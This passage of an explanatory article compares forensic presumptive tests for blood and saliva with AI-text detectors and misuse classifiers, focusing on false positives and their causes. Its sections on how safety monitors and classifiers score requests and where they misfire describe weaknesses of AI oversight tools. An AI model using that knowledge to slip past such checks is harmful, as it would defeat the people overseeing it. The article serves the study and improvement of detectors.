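# Cross-reactivity and false positives: what forensic presumptive tests imply for detectors of AI-generated text and misuse

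## What presumptive tests and text detectors measure

Forensic scientists use presumptive tests, which are quick and cheap, to screen stains and powders before any slower analysis. One of the best known uses luminol, a chemical that investigators spray on floors and walls in the dark. Luminol glows on contact with blood, even blood diluted to a few parts per million, but it also reacts to bleach. Wykoff (2020), in *Qualitative Analysis of Luminol Efficacy on Bleach-Cleaned and Paint-Concealed Blood*, describes bleach-cleaned tiles that lit up quickly when sprayed, though they had no blood on them.

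Software now screens text in a similar way. An AI-text detector estimates whether an essay or report came from a language model, a program that writes by predicting one word after another. A misuse detector checks the requests people send to such a model, or the model's answers, and flags those that look harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a mistaken flag by Latent Guard, a detector that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes a request. The request was for four synonyms for "happy" that the writer could "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay. Latent Guard flagged it because of the word "murder", while the model itself, Llama-3-8B, answered it.

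Both tests were working normally. Luminol reacted with bleach because of its chemistry, and Latent Guard reacted to a word that often appears in violent requests. In forensic science, cross-reactivity is a positive result from something other than the target substance. It is repeatable because it results from how the test works. Forensic scientists have had decades to learn which cleaning products, metals and vegetables set off their tests. Whether that experience can help predict text detectors' mistakes depends first on what each kind of test measures.

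### Target and marker

The target of a test is what its user wants to detect, such as blood, AI-written text or an attempt to cause harm. The marker is the property the test responds to. Luminol's target is blood, and its marker is the ability of the iron in haemoglobin to speed up an oxidation reaction. A common test for saliva responds to amylase, an enzyme that digests starch. The user sees the marker's effect, a glow or a colour, and infers from it whether the target is present.

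Text detectors depend on the same kind of inference, though their targets are harder to define. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) treats a detector as an instrument for measuring machine authorship, a "latent construct" that cannot be observed in the text and must be inferred from properties that can. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates three easily confused judgements: that a text resembles machine prose, that a machine produced it, and that a particular student did not write it under the conditions of the assignment. Each judgement needs more evidence than the one before, and a detector that sees only the text is best placed to make the first. The gap between evidence and target is wider for misuse detectors, which must infer a person's purpose from a few lines of text.

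Because detecting a marker does not prove that the target is present, forensic scientists use two kinds of test. OSAC, a US body that drafts rules for forensic laboratories, defines a presumptive test in its proposed *Standard for Use of Serological Testing Methods Associated with Forensic Investigations* (2023) as a screening test that indicates a material without identifying it. A positive result means that the material may be present. A confirmatory test is specific to the material and allows a conclusive identification. For blood, Wykoff lists the Kastle-Meyer colour test as presumptive and the Takayama test, which produces crystals, as confirmatory.

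Duke Law's *An overview of presumptive and confirmatory testing in the forensic sciences* (2017) explains why the two kinds of test need opposite strengths. Laboratories do not usually retest an item that screens negative, so a miss ends the inquiry, while a false positive only leads to a second test. It therefore makes sense to screen with a test that misses very little, even if it reacts to many other things. This is only a good approach if a slower second test is actually done to weed out the false positives.

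### Counting the errors

Suppose a laboratory sprays luminol on 200 stains of known origin, half of which are blood. The figures are invented.

| | Blood | Not blood |
|---|---|---|
| Luminol glows | 95 | 10 |
| No glow | 5 | 90 |

Sensitivity is the share of target items that the test flags, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-target items that it does not flag, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-target items that it does flag, here the 10 bloodless stains out of 100 that glowed, or 10%. Specificity and the false-positive rate both come from the right-hand column, so they always add up to 100%. The same arithmetic applies to essays if the column headings are changed to "AI-written" and "human-written". In Schnell's example, a detector that leaves 95% of human essays unflagged has a specificity of 95% and a false-positive rate of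 5%.

Each of these rates is calculated within a column, so it describes how the test behaves when the truth is already known. An investigator or teacher with a positive result wants to know what share of flagged items really are the target, which is calculated across the top row. That share also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything tested.

Duke Law warns that "specificity" in forensic chemistry does not always carry its statistical meaning, and that laboratories usually give the "sensitivity" of a blood test as the weakest dilution at which it still detects blood. A reagent that can detect one drop of blood in a bucket of water is sensitive in that sense, but the figure does not measure how often the reagent glows on bleach. Blood tests and text detectors can be compared only if both terms are used in their statistical sense.

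### How a text becomes a score

The simplest misuse detector is a keyword list. The program splits a request into words and adds a point for each one on the list, and a single point may be enough to flag the request. If "kill" is on the list, a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process scores one point, the same as someone who asks how to kill a neighbour. If the program looks for strings of letters instead of whole words, "skill" scores too. The marker is the presence of a listed word, which stands in for an attempt at harm. Words like "kill" are trigger words, which raise the score even in innocent text because they are common in harmful examples. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse detector that looks for stock phrases such as "For educational purposes" in an early step, but a match adjusts only the strictness of the later decision, since legitimate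 requests may contain similar phrasing.

An embedding detector compares whole texts. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings receive similar numbers. The model inside Reflex-Guard produces 384 numbers for each request. It computes a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), averages them, and scales the average to a length of one. In the plainest version of the method, the detector then measures how close the new vector lies to the vectors of known harmful requests. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

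$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the result, which lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stored harmful request, "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?", has the vector (4, 3), and that an owner's question, "My dog has eaten rat poison, what should I do?", has the vector (3, 4). Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A question about train times, at (−3, 4), has a similarity of 0 to the stored request. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags only the dog owner's question. Real detectors face the same difficulty, because both requests are about dogs and poison, and an embedding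 captures subject and wording much more readily than purpose. Here the marker is similarity to known harmful requests, and the target is again an attempt at harm.

Predictability detectors have a different target, machine authorship. They pass a text through a language model and record how probable the model finds each word, given the words before it. The standard summary of those probabilities is perplexity. For a text of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

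$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

which is the same as multiplying all the probabilities together, taking the $N$-th root and turning the result upside down. (In practice the count runs over tokens.) Suppose a sentence opens with "The cat sat", and the model gives the next three words, "on the mat", probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. Roughly speaking, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had faced four equally likely words. Had the sentence continued "under my desk", with probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, the product would be 1/8,000 and the perplexity 20.

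A detector with its threshold at 10 would flag the mat example and pass the desk example, because this method treats low perplexity as the marker of AI-generated text. A sensible detector would not judge a text of only three words. Language models tend to choose words to which they assign high probability, so a similar model should also find their prose probable. As Schnell points out, the signal can be real and still have more than one possible cause, since people write predictable sentences too. Perplexity also depends on the language model used to measure it, because different models assign different probabilities to the same text.

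With a trained classifier, nobody chooses the marker directly. Developers collect examples and label them, as human or AI, harmful or harmless, and a program adjusts its internal weights until its scores separate the two piles as well as they can. What goes in may be a set of properties that a person could name. Pudasaini and colleagues start from 38 of them, including the number of punctuation marks, the share of words that occur only once, and how far a compression program can shrink the text, which is a measure of repetition. Other classifiers take an embedding as their input. Reflex-Guard belongs to this group, as it does not apply a similarity cut-off at all but hands its 384 numbers to one of seven interchangeable classifiers. In the simplest of the seven, logistic regression, each number $x_j$ has a learned weight $w_j$. The classifier computes $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant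 that it has also learned, and squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $p$ reaches the threshold, the system blocks the request. Ahmed and colleagues set their default threshold at 0.25. A request with $z = -1$ has $p \approx 0.27$, so the system blocks it even though, by the classifier's estimate, it is more likely harmless than harmful. A lower threshold misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, the same tradeoff as in forensic screening.

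The marker of a trained classifier is whatever combination of properties happened to separate the training examples, which may have little to do with the target. If all the human texts in a collection were long stories and all the AI texts were short summaries, a classifier could score very well by measuring length. Pudasaini and colleagues point out that a high score on a benchmark, a standard test collection, proves only that the detector can tell apart the labels in that collection. The detector might be relying on differences in topic, genre or how the texts were collected.

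Developers can steer this process by choosing the training examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company did this for a misuse classifier that guards its Claude Fable 5 model. Staff wrote rules separating permitted biology questions from restricted ones, prepared training data based on those rules, and trained a smaller AI system on the data. When the classifier flags a request, the request goes to a less capable model, a step known as a fallback. Anthropic deliberately makes the restricted category wide enough to include a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign.

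The rules also restrict dual-use work, which could serve medicine or a weapon, and for this work the error count depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier flags something outside the restricted scope. A virologist's legitimate question about a dangerous pathogen is within that scope, so flagging it is correct under the company's rules. The same flag is a false positive if the goal is to detect people attempting harm. The published error rates of two misuse detectors are therefore comparable only if both developers counted errors against the same target.

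Every method outputs a number, which some products print as a percentage. Schnell considers what "98% AI-generated" could mean on a teacher's screen. It might be the probability that a machine wrote the essay, which is how most people would read it. It might also be the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, the essay's rank within a reference collection, or a raw score like $z$ mapped to a scale from 0 to 100.

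### What the comparison could establish

Forensic experience could support weaker or stronger claims about these detectors. The weakest is that false positives cluster. In the table above, luminol glowed on 10 of the 100 bloodless stains. If 10 of the 100 had bleach on them and 8 of those glowed, the false-positive rate would be 80% for the stains with bleach and about 2% (2 out of 90) for the rest, so the overall rate of 10% would describe neither group. For text, clustering would mean that the same kinds of writer and the same harmless subjects repeatedly set off a detector, while most people are never flagged.

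A stronger claim is that someone who knows how a detector works can predict where its false positives will cluster. A chemist who knows that luminol glows when it oxidises has reason to suspect that bleach, an oxidiser, will set it off, even before testing it. Similarly, if a detector is known to measure perplexity, one can suspect that it will flag formulaic human prose, and if it is known to match keywords, that it will flag figures of speech. The claim is weaker for trained classifiers, because nobody wrote down the markers they use. Their errors could cluster just as tightly, but in kinds of text that nobody would have guessed.

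Forensic practice may offer a method for finding clusters of false positives, as well as showing that they exist. OSAC's standard requires laboratories to state each test's limitations, including potential false positives, in their written procedures and to run samples of known type alongside the evidence. The equivalent for software would be a collection of texts known to be human-written, or requests known to be harmless, chosen because the detector seems likely to flag them. Whether such a collection can be as dependable as reference samples of bleach, rust and horseradish depends on how much a text detector has in common with a chemical reaction.

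## Why blood and saliva tests react to other substances

Most quick blood tests depend on a reaction in which bleach and horseradish can also take part. The investigator adds a reagent that changes colour or gives off light when it loses electrons (oxidation), and a second chemical, usually hydrogen peroxide, that takes the electrons. The two react slowly on their own, but a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, can make them react within seconds. *On the Application of Microfluidic-Based Technologies in Forensics*, a review of forensic methods, describes this step as common to all catalytic tests. In blood, the catalyst is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Living things also make enzymes called peroxidases that catalyse such reactions, which is why forensic chemists refer to haemoglobin's "peroxidase-like activity".

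### From blood to a colour or a glow

In the Kastle-Meyer test, the analyst adds a colourless form of phenolphthalein, then peroxide. If the stain contains haemoglobin, the phenolphthalein oxidises and turns pink. According to a teaching sheet from Elizabeth College, haemoglobin greatly speeds up this reaction. The pink can therefore appear without any blood if the analyst waits long enough, so the time it takes matters as much as the colour.

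Luminol relies on the same principle but produces light. The iron in haemoglobin speeds up both the breakdown of the peroxide and the oxidation of the luminol, according to *Postmortem interval estimation of human skeletonized remains through luminol chemiluminescence*, a study of whether luminol can help to date skeletons. The reaction turns luminol into 3-aminophthalate, whose electrons start out with surplus energy. Compound Interest's explainer *CSI Chemistry Luminol* (2014) describes how they release the surplus as blue light when they drop to a lower energy level.

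Substances other than blood can also cause this reaction. Horseradish and faeces contain peroxidases, and copper and iron salts contain metal ions that can also act as catalysts. Bleach works differently. *Improving Luminol Blood Detection in Forensics* points out that the active ingredient in bleach, sodium hypochlorite, is a strong oxidising agent. It can oxidise luminol directly, without a catalyst such as haemoglobin.

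Analytical chemists measure many compounds by whether they start, strengthen or block luminol's glow. But according to LibreTexts' *Luminol*, this versatility also limits the reaction's selectivity, especially in complex samples such as body fluids, where one ingredient may strengthen the glow while another dims it.

### Which substances glow as brightly as blood

Creamer, Quickenden and colleagues (2003), in *A comprehensive experimental study of industrial, domestic and environmental interferences*, tested luminol on 250 substances that are common in modern life or likely to be found near a crime scene. They measured how brightly luminol glowed with each substance, relative to haemoglobin, and how far the colour of the light shifted. A small number made it glow about as brightly as haemoglobin does: turnips, parsnips, horseradish, commercial bleach, copper metal, and some furniture polishes,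 enamel paints and car upholstery fabrics.

That is a small fraction of 250, but some of the remaining substances may also cause false positives. The short list was based on a comparison with haemoglobin, whereas investigators often use luminol to look for traces of blood that someone has tried to wash away. Blood diluted 100,000 times glows very faintly, so a substance much dimmer than haemoglobin could still pass for diluted blood.

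The fraction also doesn't measure how often luminol gives false positives in practice, which depends on what is at the scene. A kitchen where someone has been peeling parsnips, or a car with seat covers that react with luminol, will produce false positives far more often than a bare concrete floor.

### Six blood tests on the same stains

A list of other substances that react with luminol may be of little use for another blood test, even one that depends on the same reaction. *Evaluation of Six Presumptive Tests for Blood* (Tobe, Watson and Nic Daéid, 2007) compared six tests on the same materials: luminol; Kastle-Meyer; leucomalachite green, which turns blue-green with blood; Hemastix, a paper strip; Hemident, another colour test; and Bluestar, a commercial spray based on luminol.

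They chose 14 substances, most of them known for false positives or easy to mistake for blood by eye. For each test they made 25 stains of each substance on filter paper and let them dry for at least 18 hours. Then they applied the reagents and watched for four minutes, counting any visible change as a positive. The table shows how many of the 25 stains reacted for ten of the substances. "Early" means the stain changed colour before the analyst added the peroxide.

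| Substance | Luminol | Leucomalachite green | Kastle-Meyer | Hemastix | Hemident | Bluestar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper sulfate, 10% | 25 | 25 early | 25 early | 25 | 25 early | 25 |
| Ferric (iron) sulfate, 10% | 25 | 25 early | 25 early | 25 | 25 early | 25 |
| Nickel chloride, 10% | 25 | 25 early | 25 early | 25 | 25 early | 0 |
| Bleach, 5% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Ascorbic acid | 0 | 0 | 25 early | 0 | 11 | 25 |
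| Horseradish | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Potato | 0 | 6 early | 7 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Red onion | 0 | 5 early | 25 early | 21 | 6 early | 25 |
| Semen | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 early | 0 |
| Saliva | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Copper and iron salts set off all six tests, but no household item set off all six. Luminol glowed only on the three metal salts. Bluestar, which is also a luminol spray, glowed on every stain of ten of the 14 substances, including tomato and red kidney beans. The two products' results differed much more than their shared use of luminol would suggest.

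In the leucomalachite green column, 86 of the 350 stains across all 14 substances changed colour, but all 86 did so before the peroxide was added. Blood causes a colour change only after the peroxide is added, so an analyst who adds the liquids one at a time and checks the stain in between can rule out all 86. Checking after the first step therefore lowers the false-positive rate on these stains from about 25% to zero.

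Copper sulfate would be the easiest substance to mistake for blood in the Kastle-Meyer test. The stains turned blue with the first reagent, then brown and foamy with the peroxide, and within two and a half minutes all 25 had turned intense pink around the edge. An analyst who added both liquids in quick succession and looked only at the end would see the pink that indicates blood.

Checking the order of the colour changes does not rule out every false positive. Semen stains turned faintly pink 45 seconds after the peroxide was added, about as fast as blood diluted 10,000 times. Horseradish and some potato stains took minutes, as did the few stains of blood diluted 100,000 times that reacted at all. Tobe and colleagues concluded that these materials could be mistaken for very dilute blood. A strict time limit would exclude them, but also some very dilute blood.

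Even the ranking of the tests depends on which substances researchers use to challenge them. Tobe and colleagues judged leucomalachite green as specific as luminol, and Kastle-Meyer "extremely unspecific". Seven years later, Vennemann, Scott and colleagues (2014) found the opposite in *Sensitivity and specificity of presumptive tests for blood, saliva and semen*: Kastle-Meyer was both more sensitive and more specific than leucomalachite green. Tobe co-wrote both papers. The later study challenged the two tests with hypochlorite and ascorbic acid, a much narrower selection than the earlier mixture of vegetables, body fluids and metal salts. A specificity figure describes how a test performed against a particular set of substances, so it is incomplete when quoted without that set.

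### Fresh bleach and dry bleach

The most surprising figure in the table is luminol's zero for bleach. Creamer and colleagues had put bleach on their short list four years earlier, and Wykoff's bleach-cleaned tiles glowed immediately. Tobe and colleagues suspected that their stains had dried for too long and that a 5% solution may have been too weak.

Good evidence supports the first explanation. Creamer, Quickenden and colleagues (2005), in *Attempted cleaning of bloodstains and its effect on the forensic luminol test*, repeatedly cleaned bloodstained tiles, some with water and some with bleach. With water, the glow generally faded at each cleaning until the instruments could no longer detect it. With bleach, it dropped at first as the blood came off, then rose to a steady high level that looked the same as the glow from blood. Once the bleach had dried for about eight hours, its effect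 was negligible. Luminol should therefore have had nothing to react with in stains that had dried for 18 hours.

Yet Bluestar glowed on all 25 of its bleach stains, which had also dried for at least 18 hours. The bleach must have left something reactive on the paper, and whether it glowed depended on the spray's recipe. Horseradish also glowed with Bluestar but not with luminol, although fresh horseradish is on Creamer's short list for luminol. An entry that reads only "bleach: false positive" therefore omits two things that matter, drying and the recipe. For luminol, the entry is right about a floor mopped with bleach an hour ago and probably wrong about the same floor the next day, while for Bluestar it could be right both times.

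Measurements on blood itself vary just as widely. Tobe and colleagues found that earlier estimates of luminol's detection limit ranged from blood diluted 200 times to blood diluted 100 million times. They attribute such differences mostly to reagent strength and sample preparation, such as whether the blood was tested dried or in solution.

### Saliva and the thousandfold gap

Saliva tests detect amylase. Many body fluids contain it, so its presence alone is weak evidence of saliva. Saliva is distinctive because it contains an unusually large amount.

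Phadebas, a widely used test, consists of tiny starch beads with a blue dye bonded to them. In the version known as the press test, the beads sit on filter paper, which the analyst dampens and presses against a garment. Amylase digests the starch and frees the dye, which dissolves and seeps through to the other side of the paper. The manufacturer's protocol, Phadebas' *Forensic Examination of Items for the Presence of Saliva*, quotes activity measurements from 1975 in international units per litre, a standard way of stating how much work an enzyme does:

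| Fluid | Amylase activity (IU per litre) |
|---|---|
| Saliva | 263,000 to 376,000 |
| Urine | 263 to 940 |
| Blood | 110 |
| Semen | 35 |
| Sweat, nasal secretion | too low to detect |

People usually say that saliva has a thousand times the activity of urine. In the table, the ratio ranges from about 280 (weakest saliva to strongest urine) to about 1,430 (strongest saliva to weakest urine), so a thousand is a fair round number.

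A gap that wide allows the analyst to use time as a threshold. Suppose the dye comes free at a steady rate proportional to the amylase activity $a$, and the blue becomes visible once an amount $D$ has come free. The waiting time is then

$$t = \frac{D}{k\,a}$$

where $k$ is a constant for the paper and the conditions. If a saliva stain shows blue after one minute, a urine stain with a thousandth of the activity needs 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Even urine with 1/280 of the activity needs more than four and a half hours. An analyst who stops after 10 minutes, or after 40, will see the saliva and not the urine.

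The manufacturer of the press test for saliva states that, in tests at several independent laboratories, sweat, semen and vaginal secretion never reacted within 10 minutes. The protocol nevertheless allows the analyst to watch for up to 40, because some people's saliva reacts more slowly than others'. In *The Detection of Saliva*, Kell, Lalonde and colleagues (2004) tested saliva from 30 people and found that 90% of the fresh, undiluted stains reacted in under 10 minutes. They recommended running the test for 40. Stopping at 10 minutes would have missed the remaining tenth, but the manufacturer's assurance about other body fluids covers only those first 10 minutes.

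Real stains are often diluted and old. Saliva diluted a thousandfold has 263 to 376 units of amylase per litre, which is within the range for urine, so no threshold can distinguish it from urine with the same level. McAllister, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Mark Enhancement Techniques on the Subsequent Detection of Saliva*, cite an earlier warning that a month-old saliva stain and a fresh urine stain could give similar results, because amylase loses its activity quickly as a stain ages.

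Warming the paper to body temperature, at which amylase works best, has been found to increase false positives, and its benefit is doubtful. In *The evaluation and validation of Phadebas® paper as a presumptive screening tool*, Wornes, Speers and Murakami (2018) found that at 37 °C the paper was no more sensitive to saliva but reacted more often to other body fluids. *Comparative performance of the Phadebas Forensic Press Test* also found no gain from warming, on four kinds of fabric with stains up to three months old. McAllister and colleagues mention one comparison in which warming doubled the dilution that the test could detect, though the result was hard to reproduce. Wornes and colleagues also concluded that the paper is less specific for saliva than earlier reports had suggested, even though it is more sensitive to amylase.

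### Where the threshold fails

Faeces can contain as much amylase as saliva does, so neither a threshold nor a time limit will exclude them. According to a 2011 guide for defence lawyers from the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, this is because people swallow large amounts of saliva, the pancreas adds more amylase, and some of both probably survives as far as the colon. Phadebas advises analysts not to interpret a positive result as saliva where there is obvious faecal contamination. That is sound advice, but analysts may not notice a trace.

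Breast milk is a weaker source. Myers and Adkins, in *Comparison of Modern Techniques for Saliva Screening*, ran three saliva tests on the same milk stain at the Miami-Dade police laboratory. Phadebas gave a weak positive, a starch-iodine test gave a trace, and SALIgAE gave no reaction. SALIgAE was also less sensitive to saliva, detecting it when diluted up to 10 times, whereas Phadebas detected it at 100 or 200 times. Myers and Adkins suggest that this low sensitivity may also explain why SALIgAE missed the milk, so a test that doesn't react to other substances may be insensitive rather than specific.

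Another way to narrow the test is to detect the amylase molecule itself instead of its effect on starch. RSID-Saliva, a paper strip that works much like a home pregnancy test, uses antibodies, proteins that bind to one particular molecular shape. A red line appears if they bind to human salivary amylase. This should exclude amylase from bacteria or fungi, but not human salivary amylase that has reached an unexpected place, which may matter a great deal in sexual assault cases.

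An earlier report had found a worrying number of positives on worn underwear. Pham-Nguyen, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Reactivity of the RSID™-Saliva test to α-amylase present in vaginal secretions*, then tested internal vaginal swabs and external wipes from 30 women. Only 3% of their samples tested positive, and none of the internal swabs did when soaked for no more than one hour instead of two. They considered the test suitable for internal swabs soaked for up to an hour, but advised caution with external samples, where traces of urine or faeces may have contributed to the positives.

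Other researchers have found higher rates. Breathnach and Moore (2015), in *Background Levels of Salivary-α-amylase Plus Foreign DNA in Cases of Oral Intercourse*, tested underwear and swabs from women who had refrained from receiving oral sex, and 15.8% of the women tested positive for saliva. Conte, using another manufacturer's amylase strip, reported that 12.5% of vaginal swabs were positive in the early results of a study that was still recruiting volunteers.

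These figures don't necessarily contradict one another, because the researchers used different strips, samples and soaking times. They also explain the positives differently. Conte attributes them to amylase produced in the vagina, while Breathnach and Moore attribute theirs to saliva that arrived indirectly, for example on hands. If Breathnach and Moore are right, the strip correctly detected saliva, and the error would be concluding that oral sex took place.

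Laboratories have not settled on one response, partly because researchers were slow to measure these errors. The Maine state laboratory's *Identification of Saliva Method* (2025) forbids the RSID-Saliva test on female intimate swabs and on the crotch of women's underwear, because false positives are likely. For internal swabs, this rule is more cautious than the results of Pham-Nguyen and colleagues would require. *A comprehensive study into false positive rates for ‘other’ biological samples* tried 11 common tests on eight body fluids and materials, because the team had found little research on how such tests react to fluids other than their target.

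### Washing powder

Detergent makers have added amylase for decades because it breaks down starchy food stains. In *The sensitivity and specificity of Red-Starch paper for the detection of saliva* (2006), Martin, Clayson and Scrimger tested over 50 household products on this paper, which is similar to Phadebas but has red dye. Certain washing powders gave positive results, which nobody had shown before. Lawyers soon began to ask whether apparent saliva on a defendant's or victim's clothes might be detergent residue.

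In *The Evaluation of Possible False Positives With Detergents*, Novroski and Feia (2012) tested whether detergents cause false positives in two saliva tests, Phadebas and RSID-Saliva. They washed swatches of five new fabrics in a range of detergents, deliberately using far more than needed, and every swatch was negative on both tests. Undiluted detergent triggered Phadebas but not RSID-Saliva, whose antibodies bind to human amylase.

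The two studies can both be right, because washing powder contains enough amylase to cause a false positive, but a machine wash removes or destroys it. Novroski and Feia first wrote that false positives from laundered clothes were "not possible", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from five fabrics. The journal version, *Evaluation of Possible False Positives with Detergents* (Feia and Novroski, 2013), says more carefully that clothes retain no detectable amylase after a typical wash cycle. Neither version covers detergent spilled on a sleeve or left in a badly rinsed cup.

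Sameshima, Ohta and colleagues (2025), in *False positives caused by kitchen detergents in saliva testing*, tested ten Japanese kitchen detergents on a gel containing blue starch. Six gave false positives, at strengths ranging from undiluted to diluted 64 times. The researchers advise particular care with glasses and chopsticks, where investigators hope to find saliva.

### Four kinds of failure

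These false positives have different causes, so a remedy for one may not prevent another.

Faeces and washing powder contain real amylase, and horseradish contains real peroxidase. These are shared markers, meaning that the marker is present but comes from another source. The same problem affects a test for semen that responds to the enzyme acid phosphatase. Vennemann and colleagues tried the test on black, green and herbal teas, and only those made from the tea plant, *Camellia*, set it off, because the plant also contains acid phosphatase. Measuring a shared marker more accurately doesn't help, since a more sensitive amylase test will also detect more faeces. The analyst needs a second property that the other source lacks, such as the molecular shape that distinguishes human amylase from the kind in detergent.

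A second test for the same marker cannot confirm the first, because the same substance may set off both. North Carolina's state laboratory once used Phadebas and RSID-Saliva together to confirm saliva, although faeces can set off both tests. It later changed its protocol to describe RSID-Saliva as presumptive. Similarly, predictable human prose can cause a false positive in a perplexity detector, and a second perplexity detector may repeat the error.

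Copper and bleach are mimics because they produce the signal without the marker. (This depends on how narrowly the marker is defined. If it is anything that speeds up the oxidation, copper has the marker too, but bleach is still a mimic because it does the oxidising itself.) Mimics are easier to deal with because they produce the signal by a different route, which can often be detected. For example, copper sulfate colours leucomalachite green too early, and bleach stops affecting luminol once it dries.

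Some substances have the opposite effect, called suppression, in which a marker is present but the test misses it. Castello Ponce and Verdu Pascual (1999), in *Critical Revision of Presumptive Tests for Bloodstains*, got a negative result from an obvious bloodstain by adding ascorbic acid (vitamin C). Detergents with "active oxygen" can also suppress the reaction. In an experiment that Science News described, Verdú's team at the University of Valencia stained cloth with their own blood and washed it in such a detergent. The blood tests were negative, although the stains were still visible. Blood can also delay or prevent the reaction of Phadebas paper to saliva. Depending on the test, ascorbic acid can imitate blood as well as conceal it. Tobe and colleagues found that it made Bluestar glow on all 25 stains with no blood present.

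The remaining failure is misreading, in which the chemistry works as expected but the analyst draws the wrong conclusion. Tobe and colleagues ran their reagents on clean filter paper as a control. Nothing happened within the four minutes, but some minutes later the Kastle-Meyer reagent turned pink around the edges, so an analyst who checked it late would have recorded a false positive. In the Hemastix tests, all 25 potato stains turned green where the strip touched the paper, but the pads on the strips, which do react with blood, did not change. An analyst would therefore have recorded 25 false positives for potato or none, depending on whether they read the paper or the pads.

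Misreading is the easiest of the four to reduce, at least in a laboratory. In Maine, an electronic reader examines each RSID-Saliva strip after ten minutes and counts very faint pink lines as negative, and the analyst is not allowed to record a positive that appears later. Misreading is harder to reduce when police officers read the colour of a drug test at the roadside.

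## Human writing that AI-text detectors flag

Chemists predict what else will set off a blood test by asking which other substances contain the marker it detects. Similarly, an AI-text detector is likely to flag people who write in the way it treats as a sign of AI. Identifying these people requires text that certainly came from a person, so many researchers use writing from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

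### Ninety-one essays by learners of English

In the best-known study, a small experiment from early 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two of the 91 were flagged by none.

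Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which are easy for a language model to predict. To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and the average rate fell to 11.6%. (These are the published figures, as Schnell gives them; the preprint has 61.2% and 11.8%.) When they asked ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

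The two rewrites are good evidence about the cause, because they changed the vocabulary much more than the topic or the argument. They are less useful for measuring error, because essays rewritten by ChatGPT are no longer purely human, so neither 11.6% nor 57% is strictly a false-positive rate. The 61.3% figure is a false-positive rate, and it looks like the result of a shared marker, as with amylase in faeces. The original essays were predictable, as machine prose is, but for a different reason.

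The comparison between the two groups of writers is weaker. They differed in age, country and task as well as in native language, and both groups were small. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues with the opposite result. They built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admission test. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased against such writers. But a detector built for one exam has an advantage, since its developers can train it on the kind of essay it will be used to check.

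### Polished prose is predictable too

Detectors can flag accomplished writers too, so a limited vocabulary is not the whole problem. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) found that a detector built on ELECTRA, a small language model, flagged 33.5% of a sample of New York Times journalism and 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students. Half of the essays scored 0.995 or more out of 1. Some AI text scored only about 0.1, because Smirnov had generated it at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a language model pick less likely words.

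Formal writing is predictable for a different reason from learners' writing. Formal writers choose conventional words, finish their sentences and avoid slips. Current chatbots do this even more consistently. In Smirnov's study, 74% to 98% of the commercial AI output, depending on the comparison, was more predictable than the median text by a professional writer.

Smirnov also corrected the grammar of essays by non-native writers while changing little else. The essays' AI scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as for native writing that was already fluent. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, lowered the false-positive rate by enriching learners' vocabulary to make their English sound more native. Both results fit a detector that responds to predictability, because correcting grammar makes a text more predictable, while a richer vocabulary makes it less so.

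The ELECTRA detector is a trained classifier and does not calculate perplexity, but it seems to have learned to use predictability from the language model it is built on. When Smirnov tested it on pairs of texts, one by a human and one by an AI model whose text it had not seen in training, it gave the AI text the higher score about 85% of the time. This fell to 58%, not much better than guessing, when the two texts were equally predictable by the detector's internal measure.

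Smirnov's explanation of why formal prose suffers starts from what an ideal detector would compute. For a text $x$, the evidence that an AI wrote it is the ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{AI})}{p(x \mid \text{human})}$$

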